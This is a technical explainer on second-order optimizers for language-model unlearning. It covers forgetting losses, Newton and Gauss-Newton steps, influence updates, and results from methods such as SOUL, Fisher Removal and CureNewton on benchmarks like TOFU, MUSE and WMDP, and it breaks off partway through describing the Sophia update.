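# Second-order optimizers for language-model unlearning: how they work and whether curvature explains their gains

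## What forgetting objectives and second-order steps are

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Developers do this for reasons of privacy, copyright or preventing misuse. For example, a person may ask a company to delete their details under European data protection law, or a developer may want to remove information that would help someone build a weapon. The exact method is to drop the examples and train again from scratch. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so developers usually fine-tune the existing model briefly on an objective meant to remove the unwanted content.

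Most of this fine-tuning uses AdamW, the standard optimizer for neural networks, which relies only on gradients. Since 2024, a smaller group of papers has used optimizers that also estimate curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. These papers report better forgetting with less damage to the model's other abilities. But the optimizers also limit how far the weights move in each step, so either the curvature estimates or this limit could explain the gains.

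### Four forgetting losses

An unlearning run starts from two sets of examples. The forget set $D_f$ holds the examples whose influence should go, and the retain set $D_r$ holds examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, the paper that brought second-order optimizers to language-model unlearning, write the usual problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

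Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell_f$ is the forgetting loss, $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the balance between the two losses. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Some methods instead penalize the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output distribution on retain examples has moved from the old model's.

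Four objectives recur in the literature:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{sub}}|x)] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log(1 + r^{\beta})], \qquad r = \pi_\theta(y|x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

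Gradient ascent (GA) only raises the training loss on the forget set. GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set. Preference optimization (PO) trains the model to give a substitute answer $y_{\text{sub}}$, such as a refusal, to forget-set questions. The name is a little misleading, since PO doesn't compare answers. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried the original preference loss, found it unstable, and instead trained on a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer". *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced NPO, which treats the forget-set answer as dispreferred relative to the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $\beta$ controlling how far the new model may drift. In practice, NPO usually includes a retain term.

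The GA loss has no lower bound, because $\log \pi_\theta$ falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. GradDiff includes the GA loss, so it has no lower bound either. The NPO loss is the logarithm of a number above one, so it never drops below zero. PO, an ordinary training loss on new answers, also has a lower bound.

This affects how far the weights move. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a logistic regression, the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO. When they used GA to make a language model forget 1% of a small dataset, the run reached its best forgetting score at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. With a loss like that, the result depends heavily on when training stops, and any rule that shortens the steps can appear to improve forgetting.

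A lower bound on the loss does not by itself preserve the knowledge the model should keep, though. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ran GA and NPO without a retain term on a set of news articles, and stopped each run at the first epoch in which the score on retain questions fell below that of a retrained model. Both runs scored 0.0 on those questions, down from 55.2 before unlearning. NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set scored 40.5.

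### Gradient steps and AdamW

The gradient $g$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step down that slope, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta g_t$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each gradient is noisy because it comes from a small batch of examples, so most optimizers use momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average, $m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t$.

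AdamW keeps a second running average, $v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$, of the squared gradient of each weight. Its step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \left( \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon} + \omega\, \theta_t \right),$$

with every operation applied weight by weight. The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, separated it from the gradient, because a penalty inside the loss would pass through the same division as everything else and shrink some weights more than others. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes AdamW as the default optimizer in many frameworks.

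Because AdamW divides $\hat m$ by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, multiplying the whole loss by a thousand scales both a thousandfold and leaves the step unchanged. On the first step the ratio is plus or minus one (ignoring $\varepsilon$), so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly the learning rate, weight decay aside. Later, the ratio stays near one in magnitude where successive gradients agree and shrinks where they cancel. AdamW therefore controls step size too, so comparing it with a second-order optimizer means comparing two kinds of step-size control. Unlearning papers usually use a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with batches of 32 examples; Maini and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues all do, with different schedules.

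### What a Newton step does

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, and it describes the curvature in every direction. A Newton step uses its inverse to rescale the gradient:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta H_t^{-1} g_t.$$

For example, the two-parameter loss $f(a,b) = \tfrac12(100a^2 + b^2)$ has curvature 100 along $a$ and 1 along $b$, and its minimum is at $(0,0)$. At the starting point $(1,10)$, the gradient is $(100, 10)$.

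Gradient descent multiplies $a$ by $1-100\eta$ and $b$ by $1-\eta$ at each step. If the learning rate is above 0.02, $a$ overshoots by more each time and diverges, so the steep direction limits the rate for both parameters. At $\eta = 0.01$, the first step takes $a$ to zero but moves $b$ only from 10 to 9.9, and $b$ needs about 460 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. The Newton step with $\eta=1$ divides the first gradient entry by 100 and the second by 1, which moves the parameters by $(1,10)$ to the minimum. Gradient descent can't do this in one step with a single learning rate, because $a$ needs a rate of 0.01 and $b$ needs a rate of 1.

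AdamW's first step instead moves $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, $\eta$, whatever their curvatures. This removes the imbalance between gradients of 100 and 10, but the size of the step does not depend on how far away the minimum is.

Apart from momentum and weight decay, all three rules have the form $\theta - \eta P g$. The matrix $P$, called the preconditioner, rescales the gradient. It is the identity for gradient descent, $H^{-1}$ for Newton's method, and a diagonal matrix with entries $1/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon)$ for AdamW. Sophia, the optimizer used in most second-order unlearning work, rescales with a diagonal curvature estimate and then clips the rescaled step.

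The Hessian itself is hard to use for two reasons. The first is its size, since a model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. The second is the sign of the curvature. A Newton step moves toward the nearest point where the gradient is zero, and where curvature is negative that point may be a maximum. Suppose $L$ is the training loss on the forget set, with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$. GA minimizes $-L$, whose gradient is $-g$ and whose Hessian is $-H$. The Newton step is then $-(-H)^{-1}(-g) = -H^{-1}g$, which is also the Newton step for minimizing $L$, because the two minus signs cancel. Where $H$ has only positive curvature, the step therefore trains the model on the forget set again. A second-order unlearning method has to get its curvature from another source or force it to be positive.

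### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher information

The usual remedy is the Gauss-Newton matrix. A language model first computes raw scores $z$ for every possible next token, the logits, and the loss then depends on $z$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and let $H_z$ be the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Then

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[J^\top H_z J\right].$$

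For the ordinary next-token loss, $H_z$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G$ has none either. The full Hessian equals $G$ plus a term containing the network's own curvature, weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. Gauss-Newton drops that term, which is zero when the network is linear in its weights and small when the model already fits the data, since the derivatives are then small on average. Unlearning moves the model away from a good fit on the forget set, so the approximation gets worse there as the run continues.

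The Fisher information matrix comes from statistics:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)^\top\right].$$

The answers $y$ in this formula are sampled from the model, not taken from the dataset. $F$ is an average of squares, so it too has no negative eigenvalues. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) states that $G$ and $F$ are equal when the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the output distribution belongs to the exponential family with the network's output as its natural parameter. A softmax over logits with the standard next-token loss meets both conditions. For a language model, $G$ and $F$ are therefore the same matrix when both average over the same inputs, and papers use the names interchangeably.

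A common shortcut replaces the samples with the dataset's own answers. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, distinguishes this "empirical Fisher" from the Fisher itself, and *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) argues that it does not in general capture second-order information. AdamW's average of squared gradients, $\hat v$, resembles the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, so $\hat v$ alone does not make AdamW a second-order method.

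$G$ is also directly relevant to unlearning because a small weight change $\delta$ shifts the model's output distribution on a set of inputs by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12 \delta^\top G \delta$. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. If $G$ comes from the retain set, the step $+\eta G^{-1}\nabla \mathcal{L}_F$, where $\mathcal{L}_F$ is a loss that rises as the model forgets, produces the most forgetting for a given disturbance of retain behaviour, at least for small steps. The choice of examples used to estimate the curvature therefore matters a great deal.

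In practice $G$ is close to singular. The curvature is nearly zero along many directions, and dividing by it gives enormous steps. Optimizers therefore add a damping constant $\kappa$ and invert $G + \kappa I$. In the two-parameter example, $\kappa = 10$ changes the divisors from 100 and 1 to 110 and 11. A very large $\kappa$ makes them almost equal, so the method behaves like gradient descent with a small learning rate.

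### The influence-unlearning update

Before anyone ran second-order optimizers for many steps, researchers used curvature to approximate retraining in a single move. Write $\ell_i$ for the training loss on example $i$ and down-weight the forget set by an amount $s$:

$$L(\theta, s) = \sum_{i \in D} \ell_i(\theta) - s \sum_{i \in D_f} \ell_i(\theta).$$

At $s=0$ the minimizer is the original model $\theta_o$, and at $s=1$ it is the model trained without the forget set. Let $\theta(s)$ be the minimizer in between. Then set the gradient to zero, differentiate with respect to $s$ at $s=0$, and extrapolate to $s=1$:

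$$\sum_{i \in D} \nabla \ell_i(\theta(s)) - s \sum_{i \in D_f} \nabla \ell_i(\theta(s)) = 0$$

$$H\, \theta'(0) = \sum_{i \in D_f} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_o), \qquad H = \sum_{i \in D} \nabla^2 \ell_i(\theta_o)$$

$$\theta(1) \approx \theta_o + H^{-1} \sum_{i \in D_f} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_o)$$

The update is a gradient ascent step on the forget set's training loss, rescaled by the curvature of the loss on all the data. Because the full gradient is zero at $\theta_o$, the forget-set gradient is the negative of the retain-set gradient. The update is therefore also a Newton step on the retain loss, except that it uses the full-data Hessian instead of the retain-set Hessian.

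A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose we fit one number $\theta$ by least squares to ten data points, nine at 10 and one at 20. The fit is 11, and retraining without the outlier gives 10. With half the squared error as the loss, each point adds 1 to the second derivative, so $H=10$. The forget gradient is $11-20=-9$, and the update gives $11 - 0.9 = 10.1$. The remaining error of 0.1 arises because $H$ still includes the outlier's curvature.

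The errors are larger in a neural network because the derivation assumes that the model is exactly at a minimum, that the Hessian has only positive curvature (which *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) assumes explicitly), and that the forget set is small enough for a linear extrapolation. None of these assumptions reliably holds for large language models.

Two of the printed versions of the formula contain slips, so it is safer to derive it again before implementing it. Jia and colleagues combine a Hessian averaged over the training data with a gradient summed over the forget set. Taken literally, this makes the step too long by a factor equal to the number of training examples. McKinney and colleagues subtract the last term in their retraining derivation when they should add it, although the ascent step they state earlier has the right sign.

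### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Most of the comparisons use TOFU, MUSE or the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). TOFU and MUSE come from the papers that supplied the baseline results above. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | What it should keep | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, by Maini and colleagues | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | The other invented authors, real authors, world facts | Forget quality, model utility |
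| MUSE, by Lee and colleagues | BBC news articles (0.8 million tokens) or the Harry Potter books (1.1 million) | Other BBC articles, or a Harry Potter fan wiki | Verbatim recall, question answering, privacy leakage, retain performance |
| WMDP, by Li and colleagues | Hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity | General knowledge and fluency | Accuracy on WMDP, on MMLU and on MT-Bench |

TOFU is the most common of the three, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs for each fictitious author, and experimenters first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs so that they know the source of its knowledge. Because the authors do not exist, it takes little compute to make a reference model that has trained only on the retain set. For each forget-set question, the benchmark computes a truth ratio, which is the average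 probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer, corrected for answer length. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing the truth-ratio distributions of the unlearned and reference models, though later papers use the same name for other tests. A value above 0.05 means that the test does not detect a difference between the distributions. It does not show that they are the same, especially on the 1% split, which has only 40 questions. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the three kinds of material to keep, so one score near zero makes the mean low. With AdamW and five epochs of unlearning, none of the four baselines that Maini and colleagues tested on Llama-2-7B got a forget quality above 0.01 on the 1% split.

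The small forget sets also make the runs very short. At 32 examples per batch, one pass over 40 questions takes one or two optimizer steps, and one pass over the 10% split takes about 13.

MUSE uses real text and much more of it. Verbatim recall measures how closely the model continues a passage from the forget set, and a second score measures how well it answers questions about the text. Neither score should fall to zero, because some continuations and answers can be guessed. On the news corpus the retrained reference model scores 20.8 and 33.1, and a model that scores well below those figures has lost more than the forget set. Privacy leakage compares the unlearned and retrained models by how well an attacker can tell forget-set passages from unseen ones. Zero is ideal, a large negative value indicates too little unlearning, and a large positive value indicates too much. MUSE also tracks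 how utility changes as the forget set grows and as removal requests arrive one after another.

WMDP has no retrained reference, since nobody knows which pretraining documents taught the model the hazardous material. Li and colleagues supply research papers and GitHub documents as the forget set and use Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. The test consists of 4,157 four-option questions by their count (other papers give 3,668), and the unlearning method cannot train on them. Success means accuracy near 25%, the rate of random guessing, with little change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Before unlearning, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr scored 65.5% on biology, 42.9% on cybersecurity and 58.5% on MMLU. CUT, a method from the same paper that alters the model's internal activations, lowered these scores to 29.3%,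 24.9% and 57.0%. The overall MMLU average hides a sharp drop in accuracy on its virology and computer security questions, which are close to the material being unlearned.

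## Going from one Newton update to many

The influence-unlearning update uses the gradient and the Hessian only at the original weights $\theta_o$. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so both are out of date as soon as the weights move. Developers also usually stop training a language model well before it reaches the minimum that the update assumes. Recomputing the gradient and the Hessian after each step fixes both problems, but it raises questions about which direction the steps should take and where they should end.

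### Three steps on a small example

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and predicts $e^\theta$ for every count in a dataset. Its loss on a count $y$ is $e^\theta - y\theta$, which is lowest at $\theta = \ln y$. The training data are nine counts of 1 and one count of 11. Their mean is 2, so training gives $\theta_o = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Retraining without the 11 would give the target, $\ln 1 = 0$.

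At $\theta_o$ the gradient on the forget example is $2 - 11 = -9$ and the full-data Hessian is $10 \times 2 = 20$, so the influence update gives $0.693 - 0.45 = 0.243$. With the retain-set Hessian, 18, it gives 0.193. Including the outlier's curvature therefore accounts for 0.05 of the error, and treating the loss as quadratic accounts for the other 0.193.

Now take Newton steps on the retain loss and recompute everything each time. The gradient is $9(e^\theta - 1)$ and the Hessian is $9e^\theta$, so each step subtracts $1 - e^{-\theta}$:

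$$\theta_1 = 0.69315 - 0.50000 = 0.19315$$

$$\theta_2 = 0.19315 - 0.17564 = 0.01751$$

$$\theta_3 = 0.01751 - 0.01736 = 0.00015$$

The table compares this run with three others that take the same first step.

| Step | New retain gradient, new Hessian | New retain gradient, first Hessian | First gradient, first Hessian | New forget gradient, new retain Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
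| 1 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.087 | −0.307 | −0.703 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.041 | −0.807 | −3.062 |

The run that keeps the first Hessian is gradient descent with a fixed learning rate of 1/18, and it still removes most of the error left after one step. Recomputing the Hessian makes convergence much faster, but the run needs a new gradient at each step to keep moving toward the target. The third run reuses the old gradient, so it moves by the same amount each step and goes past the target.

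The last column repeats the influence update in its original form, as ascent on the forget example. Its first step matches the others because the forget and retain gradients cancel at a minimum of the full loss, but they no longer cancel after that step. Even at the retrained value $\theta = 0$, the forget gradient is −10, so the ascent continues and the model gets worse on the data it should keep. Repeated ascent therefore needs a retain gradient or a stopping rule, even with a good curvature estimate.

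Early stopping causes a similar mismatch. If training had ended at $\theta = 0.8$, the influence update would give 0.406, because the forget gradient would no longer be a good substitute for the retain gradient. A Newton step on the retain loss from the same point uses the retain gradient directly and gives 0.249.

### Why an exact Newton step can undo the ascent

Negating the forget-set loss leaves its Newton step unchanged, so near a minimum of that loss the step moves toward the minimum instead of increasing the loss. In the example, the forget example has gradient −9 and curvature 2 at $\theta_o$. Increasing its loss requires lowering $\theta$, but the exact Newton step on the negated loss is $-(-2)^{-1}\times 9 = +4.5$. Later steps converge to $\theta = \ln 11 \approx 2.398$, where the model predicts the unwanted count exactly.

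With many weights, whether the exact Newton step raises or lowers the forget-set loss depends on the direction. Let $g$ and $H$ be the gradient and Hessian of the forget-set training loss, and let $v_i$ be an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $h_i$. The step's component along $v_i$ is $-(v_i^\top g)/h_i$, which lowers the loss where $h_i$ is positive and raises it where $h_i$ is negative. A model just fine-tuned on TOFU's invented authors fits the forget set closely, so the curvature should be positive in the directions that matter.

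Adding a retain term helps only if it is large enough. In the example, GradDiff with the retain loss averaged over its nine counts has a combined gradient of $9 + \lambda$ and a combined curvature of $2(\lambda - 1)$ at $\theta_o$. At $\lambda = 2$ the Newton step is −5.5, which has the right sign but is far too long. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the step is +9.5, which is in the wrong direction. At $\lambda = 1$ the curvature is zero, so the step does not exist.

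The remedy is to replace $H$ with a positive definite matrix $C$ and to put the ascent sign in by hand. The step $+\eta C^{-1} g$ changes the forget-set loss by about

$$\eta\, g^\top C^{-1} g > 0,$$

so for small $\eta$ the loss always rises. A damped Gauss-Newton matrix qualifies as $C$. So does a diagonal of squared gradients with a small floor, which is the kind of estimate that Jia and colleagues use in SOUL.

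Another option is the Hessian of the retain loss, which has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum of that loss and shortens the step in directions that would disturb retain behaviour. In the example, dividing by the forget example's own curvature with the sign corrected gives a step of −4.5, while dividing by the retain curvature gives −0.5. Both steps have the right sign, but only the second has a sensible length. The original model is rarely at an exact minimum of the retain loss, so in practice this Hessian also needs damping or a Gauss-Newton approximation.

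### Forget gradients with retain-set curvature

Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Information Matters*, applied this combination to language models. Their method, Fisher Removal, makes one update for each batch of forget examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \hat{H}_r^{-1} g_f, \qquad \hat{H}_r = \kappa I + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j g_j^\top.$$

Here $g_f$ is the gradient on the forget batch and the $g_j$ are $m = 1024$ gradients from retain batches. The estimate is an empirical Fisher, so it has no negative eigenvalues and the sign problem does not arise. The Sherman-Morrison formula updates the inverse exactly after each new gradient, which avoids inverting a matrix from scratch. To save memory, the method keeps only diagonal blocks 48 weights wide. It rebuilds the whole estimate for every forget batch.

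A second method, Fisher Forgetting, adds random noise to the weights, with more noise where the retain curvature is low. It never uses the forget gradient.

Gu and colleagues tested GPT-Neo and OPT models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on four question-answering and word-prediction datasets. Each model had to forget 128 examples, or 256 in two rounds. They measured forgetting by exposure, which depends on how highly the model ranks a text among 1,000 reference sequences. Exposure falls by 1 when the text's rank number doubles.

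Averaged over the GPT-Neo runs, Fisher Removal ranked first of five methods for lowering exposure (mean rank 1.33, against 2.29 for gradient ascent and 2.54 for retraining). For preserving test accuracy, its mean rank was 4.08, close to gradient ascent's 4.17 and well behind retraining's 2.21. Gu and colleagues count a larger drop in exposure as better even when it exceeds the drop from retraining, which is hard to defend if the aim is to match a retrained model. On the physical-reasoning dataset Piqa, retraining lowered exposure by at most 0.22, while Fisher Removal lowered it by between 0.16 and 5.91, so some of Fisher Removal's best scores probably reflect over-forgetting. Fisher Forgetting had little effect on the same dataset, changing exposure by at most 0.09.

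The second round of removals often did much more damage than the first. On the word-prediction dataset Lambada, removing 128 examples with Fisher Removal lowered the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter models by about 3 points. After 256 examples, accuracy had fallen by 57 points for GPT-Neo and 61 for OPT. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to a similar level. One would expect this from the last column of the worked example, since Fisher Removal takes its curvature from the retain set but has no retain gradient to pull the model back.

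The method did better on texts that a model had memorized. Gu and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models for 15 epochs on medical transcriptions or Enron emails, then prompted them with the first ten tokens of 128 training texts. GPT-Neo had memorized 16 of the medical texts and 20 of the emails. Gradient ascent reduced these counts to 8 and 9, Fisher Removal to 4 and 5, and retraining to zero. On the medical texts, gradient ascent took 4 seconds, Fisher Removal 1,570 seconds, and retraining about 57,000 seconds.

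It is unclear whether curvature produced the advantage, because the two methods also had different step sizes. Gu and colleagues chose Fisher Removal's $\eta$ of $2.5\times10^{-4}$ by grid search but fixed gradient ascent at the training learning rate, $5\times10^{-5}$. They also set $\kappa = 1$, so no eigenvalue of the inverse exceeds 1 and the preconditioner can only shorten a step. It shortens steps where retain gradients are large, but where they are small, the inverse is close to the identity matrix and Fisher Removal amounts to gradient ascent at five times the baseline's rate.

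There is some evidence that curvature did limit the size of the updates. In one 125-million-parameter model, the distribution of last-layer weights after Fisher Removal had a KL divergence of 425 from that of the retrained model, compared with about 1.2 million after gradient ascent. But gradient ascent with a smaller step would also keep the weights close. A gradient-ascent run with its own grid search would have been a fairer baseline.

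### Regularized Newton steps on the retain loss

Another option is to drop the ascent and minimize the retain loss directly, as in the first column of the worked example. Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* and had trouble with near-zero curvature, because most eigenvalues of a trained network's retain Hessian are zero or close to it.

They tried two common fixes on a small image classifier with ten classes, after removing a random 80% of its training images. The pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the rest at zero, gave an update of length 3,709. Adding a damping constant of 0.001 gave an update of length 839. Both updates reduced the model's test accuracy to below 10%, no better than guessing.

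Their own method, CureNewton, adds a cubic penalty to the quadratic approximation of the retain loss:

$$\min_\Delta \; g_r^\top \Delta + \tfrac12 \Delta^\top H_r \Delta + \tfrac{L}{3}\|\Delta\|^3.$$

The constant $L$ reflects how fast the Hessian can change as the weights move. If $L$ is large enough, the expression (plus the current loss) never falls below the true loss, so minimizing it cannot make the retain loss worse. The solution is a damped Newton step,

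$$\Delta = -(H_r + \alpha L I)^{-1} g_r, \qquad \alpha = \|\Delta\|,$$

in which the damping grows with the length of the step itself. The method also keeps $\alpha$ large enough for the matrix in brackets to be positive definite, which deals with any negative curvature in the retain loss.

Two one-dimensional cases, both with a gradient of 0.01 and $L = 1$, show the effect. Where the curvature is 1, a plain Newton step has length 0.01 and the cubic rule gives 0.0099. Where the curvature is 0.0001, the plain step has length 100, damping by 0.001 reduces it to 9.1, and the cubic rule reduces it to 0.1.

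On the image classifier, CureNewton's update had length 0.36 and test accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 84.9% for retraining. All three methods used the full retain Hessian but limited the step differently, so an accurate Hessian was useless here without step-size control. The result does not show that the cubic rule beats ordinary damping, because Bui and colleagues left the damping constant at its default, and a tuned value might have worked.

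It is also weak evidence of forgetting. On the removed images, the original model's predictions were slightly closer to the retrained model's than the CureNewton model's were (a divergence of 0.001 against 0.002), even though the original had undergone no unlearning. In a clearer test, which removed a whole class, accuracy on that class fell from 86.0% to 1.4%, compared with 0% for retraining.

The full method does not scale because it stores and inverts the entire Hessian, so Bui and colleagues ran it only on this classifier, which has 20,728 weights. One removal took about 6,355 seconds, a hundred times as long as retraining.

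A stochastic version for larger models makes many updates. Each outer iteration re-estimates the gradient from one small batch and the curvature from another, then runs gradient descent on the cubic problem to find the step. The method needs only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much compute as a gradient, and never forms the Hessian itself.

Bui and colleagues applied this version to Llama-2-7B, but only to about 1.06 million weights that LoRA adds to the frozen model. The task was to sort news articles into four topics, and the method removed one topic in three rounds. Each removal took 85 seconds, compared with 4,792 for retraining.

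| Method | Accuracy on removed topic | Accuracy on retained data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.2% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Retraining | 0.0% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
| Gradient descent on retain set | 59.2% | 95.6% | 85.4% |
| Stochastic CureNewton | 16.5% | 89.0% | 70.3% |

Bui and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two rows to the Hessian, but the retain accuracy makes it hard to rule out other explanations, such as longer or noisier steps. Both methods minimize the retain loss, so the better minimizer should normally do at least as well on retained data, yet the stochastic Newton method did worse than both gradient descent and the original model. Its results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 15 points on the removed topic over three runs. Forgetting a topic label is also a much narrower task than removing knowledge from a model that writes free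 text.

### What holds for convex models

For simpler models, the benefit of curvature can be a theorem. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, bound the number of steps from the minimum of the full training objective to the minimum of the retain objective. Their Newton method recomputes gradient and Hessian each time:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \left(\nabla^2 f(\theta_k) + (M g_k + \mu) B\right)^{-1} \nabla f_\psi(\theta_k).$$

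Here $f$ is the average retain loss, $f_\psi$ is $f$ plus a quadratic regularizer of strength $\mu$, and $g_k$ is the size of the gradient of $f_\psi$. The matrix $B$ is the sum of the outer products of the retained inputs. The term $M g_k B$ is damping that fades as the gradient shrinks, so this method also combines curvature with step-size control.

To come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the retrained weights, the two methods need at most the following numbers of steps, up to constant factors:

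$$K_{\text{gradient}} = O\!\left(\frac{L\|A\|^2}{\mu}\,\ln\frac{\gamma\pi}{\mu\varepsilon}\right), \qquad K_{\text{Newton}} = O\!\left(M\sqrt{\frac{\gamma\pi}{\mu}} + \ln\frac{\gamma\pi}{\mu\varepsilon}\right).$$

In these formulas $\gamma$ is the fraction of data to remove, $\pi$ measures how badly the original model predicts that data, $A$ is the matrix of retained inputs, and $L$ now bounds the second derivative of the loss. Both methods need fewer steps when the forget set is small or the original model's prediction error on it is low. Extra precision adds few steps to Newton's method because no factor multiplies the logarithm, whereas in gradient descent's formula that factor can be very large. Doikov and Koloskova measure distances differently in each formula, so the same numbers can't be used in both, but the contrast in how the step count grows with precision remains.

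The optimizer has to be precise because their method ends by adding random noise to the weights, and the noise has to be proportional to the remaining error $\varepsilon$. The noise certifies the unlearning, meaning that for any set of possible models, the chance that the unlearned model falls in it is at most $e^q$ times the chance for a retrained model with the same noise, plus a small $\delta$, and the same holds in reverse. With $q = 0.5$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and a million weights, their bound on the final distance from the retrained weights is about 20,000 times $\varepsilon$. The optimizer's error therefore has to be about 20,000 times smaller than the final distance the user wants, which adds roughly $\ln 20{,}000 \approx 10$ to the logarithm in both formulas.

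The proof covers linear models with a convex loss whose third derivative is at most $M$ times its second. Logistic regression qualifies with $M = 1$, as does the exponential loss in the worked example. The proof also requires a regularizer that curves upwards everywhere and a start at the exact minimum, although Doikov and Koloskova say the last condition can be relaxed. A language model meets none of these conditions. The paper has no experiments, and its baseline is plain gradient descent, not AdamW. Each Newton step also takes more computation than a gradient step, so fewer steps need not mean less computing time. The theorem is good evidence that curvature can speed up convergence to the retrained model when that model is the unique minimum of a convex objective, but it does not cover ascent on a forgetting loss.

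### One influence step against SOUL

Jia and colleagues turned to repeated updates because they expected iteration to make up for the approximations in influence unlearning. Their method, SOUL, uses Sophia to optimize a forgetting loss over many steps. They compared it with a single influence update on TOFU's 10% forget set, using Llama-2-7B. Accuracy here is the share of questions for which the model's answer is closer in meaning to the right answer than to the wrong alternatives.

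| Model | Weight updates | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 85.25% | 85.75% |
| Influence unlearning | 1 | 84.25% | 86.00% |
| SOUL with GradDiff | about 2,000 | 10.25% | 72.25% |

The influence update barely changed the model, while SOUL removed most of the correct answers but also lowered the retain-set score by 13.5 points. In Jia and colleagues' printed examples, the SOUL model outputs strings of brackets in response to forget-set questions, so part of the low forget-set score reflects broken output.

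This comparison can't show whether curvature helps, because SOUL takes many steps and influence unlearning takes one. SOUL passed over 400 examples five times with a batch size of 1, which gives about 2,000 updates if the weights change after every batch. Sophia's clipping limits each update to the learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ per weight, but 2,000 updates can still move a weight by 0.01. SOUL also trained on the retain set throughout, while the influence formula has no separate retain term. Jia and colleagues attribute the weak result of influence unlearning to its static, one-shot nature. Their results support that explanation and show that iterating helps. In the worked example, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate also gained from iteration, without updating its curvature estimate.

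## Running a forgetting loss under the Sophia optimizer

Each of SOUL's roughly 2,000 updates follows the Sophia rule. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) designed Sophia for pretraining language models and found that it reached the same validation loss as AdamW in half as many steps on models of 355 million to 1.5 billion weights. Sophia keeps one curvature estimate per weight, so it needs about as much memory as AdamW. These estimates are noisy and go out of date, so Sophia limits how far each weight can move in one step.

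### The update in order

One step works on a batch of examples with loss $L_t$. After the gradient and curvature calculations, every operation applies to each weight separately.

1. Compute the gradient, $g_t = \nabla L_t(\theta_t)$.
2. Average it over time, $m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t$.
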